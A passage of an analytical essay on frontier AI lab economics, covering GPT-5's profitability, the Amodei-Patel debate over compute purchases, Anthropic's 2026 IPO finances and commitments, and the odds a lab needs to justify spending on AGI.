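| Staff who run and sell the products | $1.2 billion | 40% of pay and stock awards |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
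| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion | 2024 spending, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |
| Research and development, 16 April to 7 August | $5.3 billion | 35% of an estimated $15 billion for the year |

Subtracting inference costs from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of about 30%. The other running costs reduce that to roughly zero, even before the fifth of its revenue that OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft. The gross profit is also well short of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. At the same rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to earn that back. OpenAI replaced it after four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

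The revenue estimate is solid. Epoch's calculation uses $13.1 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports $13.07 billion from the company's audited accounts, which reached the press. The gross margin is less certain, but even at 45%, the top of the study's range, gross profit would be only $2.7 billion.

The research figure depends on an arbitrary starting date. Sevilla and colleagues start counting in April 2025, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3. But earlier research also contributed to GPT-5, and some of the spending after April will help later models. The 35% share also looks too high. If research spending grew 2.3-fold over a year, as the study assumes, the sixteen weeks before launch account for about 29% of the 2025 total. That is $4.3 billion, still more than twice the gross profit.

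Free users, who took up nearly half of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025, make a bigger difference to the result. Counting only the cost of serving paying customers would raise the gross profit to about $4 billion, close to the lower research figure. But free access is OpenAI's main form of advertising, so the company could not drop that cost and expect to keep all the revenue.

A longer period also narrows the gap but does not close it. Amodei's example compares one year's training cost with the next year's sales. OpenAI's research costs in 2024 were about $6.5 billion, if they grew at the same 2.3-fold rate, and its gross profit in 2025 was about $4.3 billion. A gap also remains if we include GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-5 in December. By early March 2026, the models had together earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in research costs.

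Amodei and Epoch may also mean different things by the cost of a model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites estimates of $100 million to $1 billion for a single frontier training run, which GPT-5's gross profit would cover. Epoch's figure also includes researchers' pay, data and failed experiments. A lab has to pay for those to produce a frontier model, so the broader figure is the better test of the business. Amodei's claim could therefore be true of training runs even if the lab doesn't recover what it spends on research.

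### Whether losses would end if spending stopped growing

Amodei says labs lose money because they are still increasing their training budgets many times over. He gave the example of a lab whose budget has levelled off. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference. The inference supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. It still trains new models every year, but each costs about as much as the one before.

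A lab like this makes money on its compute when its gross margin exceeds the share of compute it uses for research and training. In Amodei's example, the margin is 67% and that share is 50%. If the margin were 50%, the lab would break even before counting salaries and other costs.

Growth changes the result because a lab trains next year's model with this year's revenue. Suppose a lab has a 50% gross margin and spends as much on training each model as it will spend on running it the following year. This year it spends $50 billion on inference, which brings in $100 billion. If it stays the same size, the remaining $50 billion pays for training the next model. If it triples in size every year, running the next model will cost $150 billion, so the lab spends $150 billion on training this year and loses $100 billion.

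OpenAI's 2025 figures don't fit the profitable version. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent $8.8 billion on inference and $8.3 billion on research compute, close to Amodei's even split. But its gross margin was only 33%, so it would have lost about $4 billion on compute alone even if it had stopped growing. It could have broken even later by freezing its research budget while sales rose. At the same margin, the $50 billion of annualised revenue it reported in September 2026 would yield about $16.5 billion of gross profit a year, slightly more than its total research spending in 2025.

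That calculation assumes that customers would have stayed with OpenAI while its rivals kept spending more. Patel objected to Amodei's argument on these grounds. He said that a frontier lab has to train the next model to stay in business, and that a lab that stopped would "make profit for two months" before losing its margin. Customers will pay much more than the cost of inference only while the alternatives are worse, so a lab has to keep improving its models even if spending levels off.

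Amodei replied that competition does not have to eliminate profits in an industry with only a few companies. He compared AI to cloud computing, where three or four firms remain profitable because a new entrant would need enormous amounts of money and skill and would lower everyone's prices by entering. He expects AI models to differ from one another more than cloud services do. He also thinks training budgets must level off eventually, since compute is growing threefold a year and he expects even an economy transformed by AI to grow by only 10% to 20% a year.

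That reply explains how several labs that all keep improving could make money, but it doesn't show that one of them could stop improving. Amodei also described the levelling off as happening once AI had become what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center", which is close to most definitions of AGI. Labs that can't become profitable before then would need AGI, or at least enough investors who expect it.

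### How fast customers leave a model

Zhang and colleagues measured how long customers stay with a model. They used weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Developers can switch models there by changing one line of code. The study tracked each model version's share of all spending, starting four weeks after launch to give customers time to adopt it.

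The median frontier version lost half its share within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. The older models did not get worse, and their prices rarely changed.

A falling share does not always mean falling revenue. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8% less than at the start. If spending on OpenRouter had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, a typical version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

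OpenRouter's customers also switch more easily than most. Large companies with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and they take longer to test and install a new model. The rate of switching also varies by use. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks but took about seven months to lose half their share of role-play, and they lost none in translation. Still, new models quickly replace old ones across Anthropic's whole business. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Many of those customers probably moved from one Claude model to another, so the figure shows how often Anthropic must replace its products but is little evidence of how many customers it loses to rivals.

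A model with so short a life has to earn a great deal soon after launch. Zhang and colleagues' method, applied to the growth rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a version's lifetime revenue as about six to eight months of sales at its early rate. With a 60% gross margin, a model that cost $1 billion to develop needs annualized revenue of about $3 billion within a month of launch to recover that cost. At GPT-5's 30% margin, it would need about $6 billion.

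This may be too strict, because a lab's research money also produces data, methods and partly trained models that carry over into later versions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this knowledge loses between 39% and 50% of its value a year as rivals catch up, compared with about 96% for a single version. No lab reports how its spending is split between the two, so Zhang and colleagues tried different splits for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Revenue minus inference costs didn't cover the loss in value under any split unless they left out the cost of OpenAI's free users. At the slower rates that official statistics use for software, both companies showed a surplus.

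The same estimates weaken the argument that growth causes the losses. If half of the two labs' research compute went into individual model versions, only about two fifths of the total added to the value of what they owned, and the rest replaced value lost to obsolescence. If all of it went into versions, the share that added value falls to between a fifth and a quarter. The labs would therefore have had to spend most of the money just to keep their positions.

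Patel's figure of two months is too short, though. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a leading lab that stopped releasing while its rivals continued would lose about 29% of its share in two months, half in four, and 87% in a year. Prices for existing models rarely fall, so the lab would make fewer sales but keep the same percentage margin on each.

If every leading lab stopped developing new models at once, each would lose about 41% in a year, all of it to open-weight models. That estimate assumes that open-weight models keep improving at the same pace, which is doubtful if much of their progress comes from copying the leaders. The industry could therefore keep selling existing models at a profit for some time, though no lab could safely stop alone.

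### Whether Anthropic's 2026 profit changes the verdict

Anthropic's recent results are much better than OpenAI's were in 2025. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), and Lorica points out that this was after subtracting the cost of training new models.

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated the company's gross margin for that quarter at about 44%. The published figures suggest a higher margin. Compute for training and inference together cost 48% of revenue, so the margin after inference alone must have been at least 52%. Other direct costs, such as fees to cloud companies, could make the gross margin lower than that.

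A quarterly operating profit is a harder test than the one Epoch applied to GPT-5, because Epoch compared the model's gross profit only with the cost of the research that came before it. In the second quarter, Anthropic's sales covered research on its future models, even as its operating expenses rose from about $6.4 billion in the first quarter to $10.6 billion in the second and $17.5 billion in the third. If current sales can pay for current research, they can also pay for the smaller amount that went into the models on sale. Anthropic had a loss in the third quarter but still made about $400 million over the second and third quarters combined.

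So Sevilla and colleagues' suggestion that other labs were probably in a similar position to OpenAI no longer holds for Anthropic. OpenAI has not shown the same improvement. Its costs were about $17 billion in the second quarter, excluding stock pay, and its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. Even with a 60% gross margin, twice the estimate for GPT-5, it would have had $6 billion, which would cover the previous quarter's research only if research made up a small part of its costs.

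A shortage of compute may also have contributed to Anthropic's profit. Amodei told Patel that when demand exceeds a lab's forecast, customers use capacity that would otherwise go to research, so the lab makes more money but trains less. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, so this could explain part of the improvement. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity but still had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, so the shortage is unlikely to explain all of it.

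The third quarter also partly shows what happens when a lab's models fall behind. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth to a period when users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions data retention problems and possible seasonal effects. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47%. Either customers left more slowly than the OpenRouter figures might suggest, or enough new ones replaced them. But Anthropic kept releasing models throughout, so its results don't show what would happen if it stopped.

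Azhar (2026), whose publication worked with Epoch on the GPT-5 study, concludes in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* that Anthropic looks able to become reliably profitable. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Because its compute bills are fixed, a few poor releases could turn a healthy margin into a loss within months.

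### What a month of delay costs a model

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for 127 days. Launching it a month later, with the same replacement date, would have cut that time by almost a quarter. The same delay would cut less than 1% from the sales period of a product that sells for ten years.

A finished model also loses value while it waits for release, because rivals keep improving. At the rate in Zhang and colleagues' model, a frontier version that launched a month late would win a market share about a fifth smaller. If the market grew by 10% in that month, the loss in lifetime revenue would be closer to 13%. The lab would make up some of that loss by selling its previous model in the meantime, and it could use the time to improve the new one.

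A month's delay would cost each leading lab much less if they all delayed together than if it delayed alone, because other labs' newer models cause most of the decline.

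## Why a lab that expects AGI soon still needs revenue first

Labs sell a model for a few months, but they order the compute to train and run it one or two years in advance. A lab can therefore be right about AGI and still go bankrupt if its revenue arrives a year later than it planned. Dario Amodei gave Patel this reason in February 2026 for not ordering as much compute as Anthropic can get, even though he expects something close to AGI within a few years.

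### Amodei's argument

Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and his hunch was one to three years. He was less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it might take another year or two, but said he could "stretch it to five years".

Adoption takes time even when a product works. A programmer at a start-up can begin using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, straight away, while a large company first needs approval from its lawyers and security staff. Medicine is slower still, because a cure discovered by AI would have to go through clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Amodei pointed out that Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

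A lab has to pay for compute on the agreed dates, however many customers it has. In early 2026, Amodei had to decide how much compute to buy for the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had reached roughly $10 billion a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year, enough in theory to buy that much compute annually. Amodei assumed such an order would run for five years and cost $5 trillion.

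If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, and the lab would be $750 billion a year short. Amodei said that even with $800 billion of revenue, nothing could save a company that had bought that much compute.

The $750 billion is the annual gap at the start of the contract. If revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would catch up with the bill in about ten months, and the lab would need about $400 billion to cover the shortfall until then. If tenfold growth resumed after a one-year delay, revenue would start at $100 billion and take a year to catch up, and the lab would need about $610 billion. Both sums leave out salaries and other costs. If growth stopped altogether, the gap would stay at $750 billion a year.

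Amodei's claim is therefore a little too strong. A lab in this position could survive if investors believed that the revenue was only late. But it would need much more than the roughly $259 billion Anthropic has raised in its history, and it would have to raise it just after missing its forecast.

### Anthropic's growth since then

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster in 2026 than in either of Amodei's paths. The table compares four times each quarter's revenue with each path's level in the middle of that quarter.

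| Revenue at a yearly rate | Fivefold growth | Tenfold growth | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2026 | $12 billion | $13 billion | $19 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $18 billion | $24 billion | $46 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $27 billion | $42 billion | $68 billion |
| End of 2026 | $50 billion | $100 billion | |
| End of 2027 | $250 billion | $1 trillion | |

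Anthropic would reach $100 billion by the end of the year if it grew by about 30% a quarter. It grew by 47% in the third quarter, so it could well finish 2026 ahead of the tenfold path.

Ordering $1 trillion of compute would still have been a mistake. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, slightly less than Amodei's slower path. At that pace, revenue would reach about $560 billion a year by the end of 2027, $440 billion short of that amount. Even that pace is unlikely to last. According to Kahn, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it expects growth to slow, and it forecasts revenue of at most $200 billion for 2028.

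Ordering too little compute also costs money. Anthropic paid extra for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter because it had not reserved enough. Even if it paid double the long-term price, the extra cost would have been about $2.5 billion, plus any lost sales. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions a lab could owe after ordering too much.

### Why labs don't use all their compute for training

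A lab that expects AGI to make its current products obsolete still has a reason to keep selling them. Amodei told Patel that no lab stops selling and uses every chip for training, because a lab without revenue could not raise money or sign compute deals, so it would have less compute the following year. (A few smaller labs do plan to sell nothing before they reach superintelligence, and they rely on investors.) A lab that used all its compute to serve customers would also fail, because its models would fall behind.

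Extra training compute also brings diminishing returns. Amodei described the gains as logarithmic, so each doubling of compute improves a model by roughly the same amount. In his example, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the training share to 70% would cost $20 billion and give the lab 1.4 times as much training compute, which would improve the model about half as much as a doubling would. If there were enough demand, the same $20 billion spent on inference would support $60 billion of sales, which could pay for far more training the next year.

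Amodei thought a lab already spending $50 billion a year on training might do better to spend the next $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers. Patel replied that further training of a genius-level AI could still be worth a great deal, even with diminishing returns.

Labs don't fully control how much of their compute goes to research, because they choose the total in advance and customer demand then determines how much is left.

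OpenAI's split in 2025 was close to even, but Anthropic seems to put much more into research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, according to Kahn. Together, these exceed Anthropic's total compute bill of about $9 billion, so they probably include other costs. If serving customers accounted for only $2.4 billion of that bill, research accounted for nearly three quarters of it. Anthropic could afford this because it earned almost seven dollars for each dollar it spent on serving customers, compared with three in Amodei's example.

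### Patel's objections

Patel argued that a lab with a "country of geniuses" wouldn't have to wait for customers. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run them.

Amodei replied that such an AI might arrive in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, and that a lab that had ordered trillions of dollars of compute for the earlier date would be bankrupt by then. Patel's point is still a good one once the AI arrives, since a lab could use it for software or research without waiting for a regulator. But the lab earns nothing from better research until someone buys the result. To cover $1 trillion a year, its new businesses would need to earn about ten times Alphabet's 2024 profit almost immediately.

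Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much by buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei accepted that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

By Amodei's own figures, the competitor's advantage would be modest. A trillion dollars buys 3.3 times as much compute as $300 billion, and he estimated that the industry's compute was tripling every year, so the cautious lab would be about a year behind. Whether a lab can accept that depends on how much a year's lead is worth, which could be a lot if AI had begun to speed up AI research. A competitor like Google is also unlikely to go bankrupt.

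Patel's last objection was that Amodei was buying compute like someone who thought AGI was ten years away. Amodei replied that he found it hard to imagine AI not bringing in trillions of dollars a year before 2030, and that the industry as a whole was already building for that. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, tripling each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt each year, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

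Spending forecasts are much lower than this. Wachter and Wachter's figures for the five largest buyers show capital spending rising by about 44% in 2027, and Goldman Sachs expects the total to reach only $1.6 trillion in 2031. Amodei's estimate doesn't remove the risk that the industry builds for trillions in revenue, the revenue comes late, and someone has to bear the loss.

### Whether Anthropic's commitments are cautious

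Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are spread over payments that run until 2045, whereas the order that Amodei refused to make was for $1 trillion every year. Anthropic's payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which is less than half of the $250 billion that it would earn on his slower path.

Some of the commitments are also less firm than others. EconoTimes reports that of the $895.4 billion in commitments Anthropic reported on 2 November, about $213.8 billion came from deals that Anthropic had a right to end or whose conditions had not yet been met.

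Anthropic also appears to have ordered less computing capacity than OpenAI, its main rival. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic planned at least 10 gigawatts, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30. The details of many OpenAI deals were unclear, so the true difference may be smaller.

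Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to spend with it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. That would cover only 15% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay in the year from October 2026. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that agree to minimum spending over several years.

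A simple test is how long Anthropic could keep paying its bills if it stopped growing. It had about $264 billion, counting its cash and available credit at the end of September and the money it raised in November. The table assumes that Anthropic makes its committed payments on schedule and spends another $20 billion a year on everything except compute, about the same rate as in the second quarter.

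| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | When the money would run out |
| --- | --- |
| None | Around the start of 2029 |
| $34 billion, half the present rate | Autumn 2029 |
| $68 billion, the present rate | After 2030 |

At its present revenue, Anthropic would have about $17 billion left at the end of 2030. This fits Amodei's statement that the company plans to survive a low-growth scenario. But the margin is thin, and the calculation leaves out the further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for compute without a fixed commitment. It also assumes that Anthropic could keep its customers without buying more compute, but Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has signed for.

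The result also depends on the November share sale. Without it, Anthropic would run out of money in the summer of 2029 at its present revenue. When it signed most of these contracts, it was therefore counting on either more growth or more money from investors.

### How long investors can replace revenue

AI companies' share prices had been swinging sharply when Anthropic sold its shares, and that week the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in value. Prices later recovered in part, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Despite the fall, Anthropic set its share price above the range it had first offered, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*.

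So investors will still fund a lab while the market falls, at least if its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. But the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised would pay for only about one year of its compute commitments at the rate due from late 2027. A lab can't expect to raise that much every year, especially if its revenue is disappointing.

OpenAI depends on investors more than Anthropic does. At its third-quarter rate, it loses about $44 billion a year, not counting stock pay, so raising as much as Anthropic did would cover less than three years of losses. It has also had to answer doubts about its growth. Fortune (2026) described a report that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that the company was meeting its objectives and faced a "vertical wall of demand".

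Labs and their suppliers can also borrow. In November, the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total. It put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and warned that this financing could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

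The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because some suppliers, such as Google, also invest in the labs that pay them. If Anthropic's revenue fell, Google might become less willing to invest just when Anthropic needed the money. The bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, listed late profits among the risks from AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Bailey's concern is the same timing problem that Amodei described, applied to the whole financial system.

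Borrowing is already expensive for the labs. The planned loan for Anthropic's chips, for example, has a yield above 10%. *Anthropic's $895 Billion Compute Gamble Casts Shadow Over Imminent $100 Billion IPO* (Prior, 2026) reports that analysts thought Anthropic might get a "junk" credit rating, which would mean a substantial risk that it fails to repay its debts. Many pension funds and insurers limit how much junk-rated debt they hold.

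If a lab's revenue were a year late, being refused a loan would be a greater danger than the interest on one. Borrowing $100 billion at 10% for a year would cost $10 billion, which alone would not bankrupt the lab. But lenders gain nothing extra if AGI makes the lab enormously profitable, and they can lose everything they lent if it fails, so they have less reason than shareholders to bet on AGI arriving soon.

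### Labs with profitable parents

The timing problem is much less serious for labs whose parent companies make money from other businesses. In February 2026, Amazon planned to make $200 billion of capital investments that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). If AI revenue arrived two years late, revenue from advertising, shopping and cloud customers would still cover most of their costs.

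Large tech companies that run their own AI labs can't ignore revenue forever. Their spending has grown so much that they now borrow to cover part of it, and their shareholders can press them to cut back. But they can decide gradually whether to do so, while an independent lab has to pay its bills on fixed dates.

This also weakens Amodei's answer to Patel about competitors. OpenAI might go bankrupt if it ordered too much compute, but Google could order too much and still survive until AGI arrived. An independent lab's failure could even help its richer rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would lose the rent it paid, but they could train their own models on the capacity they had reserved for it.

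### What a shortfall would do to AI progress

Weak revenue could delay AGI. Labs pay for compute with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. If revenue falls short, labs order fewer chips, models improve more slowly, and the revenue that investors hoped AGI would bring arrives later.

By contrast, Anthropic's revenue growth over the past year helped it raise money and sign contracts for computing power, which should help it train better models. In November 2025 it announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States. Its revenue then grew about twelvefold in a year, and by November 2026 its compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion.

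How much a shortfall would delay AGI depends on how much progress comes from compute. If the industry's compute tripled every year, it would grow 81-fold in four years. If growth fell to 50% a year, the same increase would take almost eleven years.

The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers also find ways to get more out of each chip. If their methods became three times as efficient every year, the progress that labs would have made in four years with compute tripling would take just under six years with the slower growth in compute. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so those gains would probably slow too. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate sharply. Shortages of data or energy could slow it, they wrote, and AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it.

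A revenue shortfall might not slow research at first. Labs would still receive the chips they had already ordered, and with fewer customers to serve, they could use more of them for training. Amodei told Patel that a lab that overestimated demand would lose money but have "all the compute for research in the world". A struggling lab might put more into research, hoping to win customers with a better model before it ran out of cash. Progress would slow a year or two later, when the lab could no longer pay for its next order.

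A fall in share prices could have the same effect even if AI was improving as fast as ever. The Bank of England linked this autumn's higher interest rates partly to energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East, neither of which is related to AI progress. But higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance, and investors who want a higher return will pay less today for profits that depend on AGI.

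## The case that outcomes after AGI outweigh revenue before it

A lab has to survive until AGI to profit from it, which is why Dario Amodei worries about running out of money a year too early. Others in the industry think outcomes after AGI matter so much that revenue before it hardly counts. If AGI multiplied the world's output, or gave its builder a lead no rival could close, it would be worth far more than decades of profit from chatbots and coding tools. Even a small chance of building it could then justify losing hundreds of billions of dollars.

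### Who has made the argument

In 2024, Sam Altman told students at Stanford that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could "figure out a way to pay the bills" while it built AGI (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*). The $50 billion figure sounded like an exaggeration at the time, but OpenAI now loses money at close to that rate. Altman still concedes most of Amodei's point by saying that OpenAI has to be able to pay its bills.

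OpenAI's website also used to advise investors to view an investment in its for-profit company "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This fits the view that AGI matters more than profit, but it suggests that shareholders might not be the ones to gain.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. He reasoned that Google could use spare data centres for its other services, so his argument doesn't depend on AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came closer to Altman's view in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse to be unprepared if superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) arrived early. Both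 companies earn large advertising profits, so they could absorb the losses if they overspent.

### A lab that sells nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has taken the argument furthest. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 to build superintelligence without selling anything else first. Fortune (2025) reported that SSI's website describes a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product".

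A lab without products has no launch deadlines and can use all its compute for research. Sutskever told Patel in a 2025 interview that this narrows the gap with larger labs, which spend much of their money on serving customers. But the gap is still wide. Sutskever's lab, SSI, has raised about $8 billion in total, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, while Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026.

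Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in SSI in July 2026. Neither company disclosed the amount, but FutureSearch estimates it at $5 billion. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year, and that its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI might release its first product. No product followed, and FutureSearch gives SSI an 8% chance of showing anything this year.

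After more than two years, SSI has about 50 employees, a $32 billion valuation and no model, product or published paper. Outsiders can't tell whether its research is working. SSI has shown that a famous researcher can raise billions of dollars without revenue, but $8 billion is less than 1% of what Anthropic has committed to spend.

Sutskever told Patel that SSI might release something earlier than planned if superintelligence turned out to be far away, or if people needed to see powerful AI to prepare for it. Altman gave the students at Stanford a similar reason for OpenAI's releases, saying that building AGI "in a basement" while the world knew nothing about it would not make OpenAI a good neighbour. A lab could have this reason to release products even if it didn't need revenue.

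### The odds a lab would need

The argument comes down to a short formula:

chance of success needed = spending ÷ (value of the prize × share the lab keeps)

Suppose a lab spends $900 billion, about as much as Anthropic has committed, for a chance at a prize worth $20 trillion. If it keeps the whole prize, it breaks even with a 4.5% chance of success. If it keeps only a tenth, or $2 trillion, it needs a 45% chance.

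A prize of $20 trillion is small for a technology that could do nearly all intellectual work. Profit of $1 trillion a year, less than 1% of world output, would be worth that much at a multiple of 20. If AGI raised world output by 10%, the gain would be about $12 trillion a year, worth $240 trillion at the same multiple.

| Prize | Share the lab keeps | Other assumption | Chance of success needed |
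| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 trillion | All | | 4.5% |
| $20 trillion | A tenth | | 45% |
| $20 trillion | A tenth | Prize comes five years after the spending, and investors want 10% a year | 72% |
| $20 trillion | A tenth | Ordinary sales repay half the spending | 22.5% |
| $240 trillion | A tenth | | 3.8% |
| $240 trillion | 2.2% | | 17% |

The last row uses William Nordhaus's estimate of the share of an innovation's value that innovators have kept in the past. The fourth row shows why even a firm believer in AGI should care about revenue. Each dollar of spending recovered through ordinary sales no longer depends on AGI, which makes the gamble easier to justify.

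The result depends heavily on the size of the prize, the easiest number to exaggerate. Someone who assumes a prize ten times larger can accept a tenth of the chance of winning it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them. Such promises keep investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. This criticism applies better to the prize than to the timing, because some lab leaders have given dates that can be checked within a few years.

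Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that some lab's AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. If four labs were equally likely to get there first, each would have a 15% chance. That would be enough to justify the spending if the winner kept all of a $20 trillion prize, but far too little if it kept a tenth. If all four would succeed together and keep a tenth each, each would have the full 60% chance, and the spending would be worthwhile. However, Clark's forecast is about technology, and a lab could train such a model without making trillions of dollars from it.

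The formula also assumes the lab is still in business when AGI arrives. If it has an even chance of staying solvent until then, the required odds double, to 9% if it keeps everything and 90% if it keeps a tenth. Spending more can lower its chance of staying solvent.

A further difficulty is that the formula tests the whole $900 billion, while a lab has to decide how much to spend, which depends on how much the extra money would raise its chance of success. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of winning the $20 trillion if it spent $300 billion, and a 12% chance if it spent $900 billion. Both plans pass the test, because they need chances of only 1.5% and 4.5% to break even. But the extra $600 billion adds only two percentage points, worth $400 billion, so the lab should choose the smaller plan.

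### How much of the prize the builder would keep

OpenAI once expected so much profit from AGI that it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Its non-profit parent would have received the rest. Altman said in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. OpenAI gave its investors ordinary shares that October.

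Amodei, who also expects several winners, told Patel that profits might eventually disappear if AI models could build other AI models, because the ability could spread until there was "no moat around anything at all". He thought this would happen long after the "country of geniuses", while Patel thought it might come sooner. AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which AGI would make plentiful, and new ideas in AI already spread faster than almost any other technology. AGI could therefore be very valuable to the world without being worth much to the company that built it.

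The first lab to build AGI would keep more of the gains if its AI improved itself quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small differences in skill between labs could then become large differences in capability. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, which is a short lead when progress is steady. If a lab could make several years of progress in those eight months, its rivals might never catch up.

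Customers usually keep much of the value of a new technology, even when few companies sell it. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that measured how much money people would accept to give up AI chatbots, and found that the benefit to users was well above what the companies earned from them. Amodei expects the same if AI cures diseases. The AI company and the drug company would split some of the money, but patients would receive an "enormous consumer surplus", meaning a benefit much larger than what they paid.

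Governments could take a large share of what remained. When energy prices jumped in 2022, Britain added a windfall tax on North Sea oil and gas profits, and the combined tax rate later reached 78%. At that rate, a lab that won the whole $20 trillion would keep $4.4 trillion, and the chance of success it needed would rise from 4.5% to about 20%. A government that thought AGI was a matter of national security could go further and take ownership, as the United States did in 1946 with all fissile material, including any that private companies produced. Governments could also limit a lab's profits by deciding who may use its models. Cunningham and colleagues see the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as a reason to take political barriers more seriously.

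Investors would also need their shares to be valuable to them after AGI. If AGI made most goods very cheap, an extra million dollars would improve an investor's life less than it does now. The money would still buy whatever remained scarce, such as land or compute, but only if courts and governments kept enforcing ownership through a period of upheaval. However, someone who expects AI to take their job might want shares in a lab as insurance, because the shares would pay out when their wages disappeared. That person could reasonably pay more for them than their expected value.

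### How money and AI progress feed each other

Clark's forecast and the hope of a lasting lead both depend on recursive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the labs are to it. They ask what would happen if labs stopped adding researchers and chips. Better models would still help find better training methods, which would produce better models. Progress would speed up without further help only if this product came to more than one:

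return to research × effect of better models on research × effect of better methods on models

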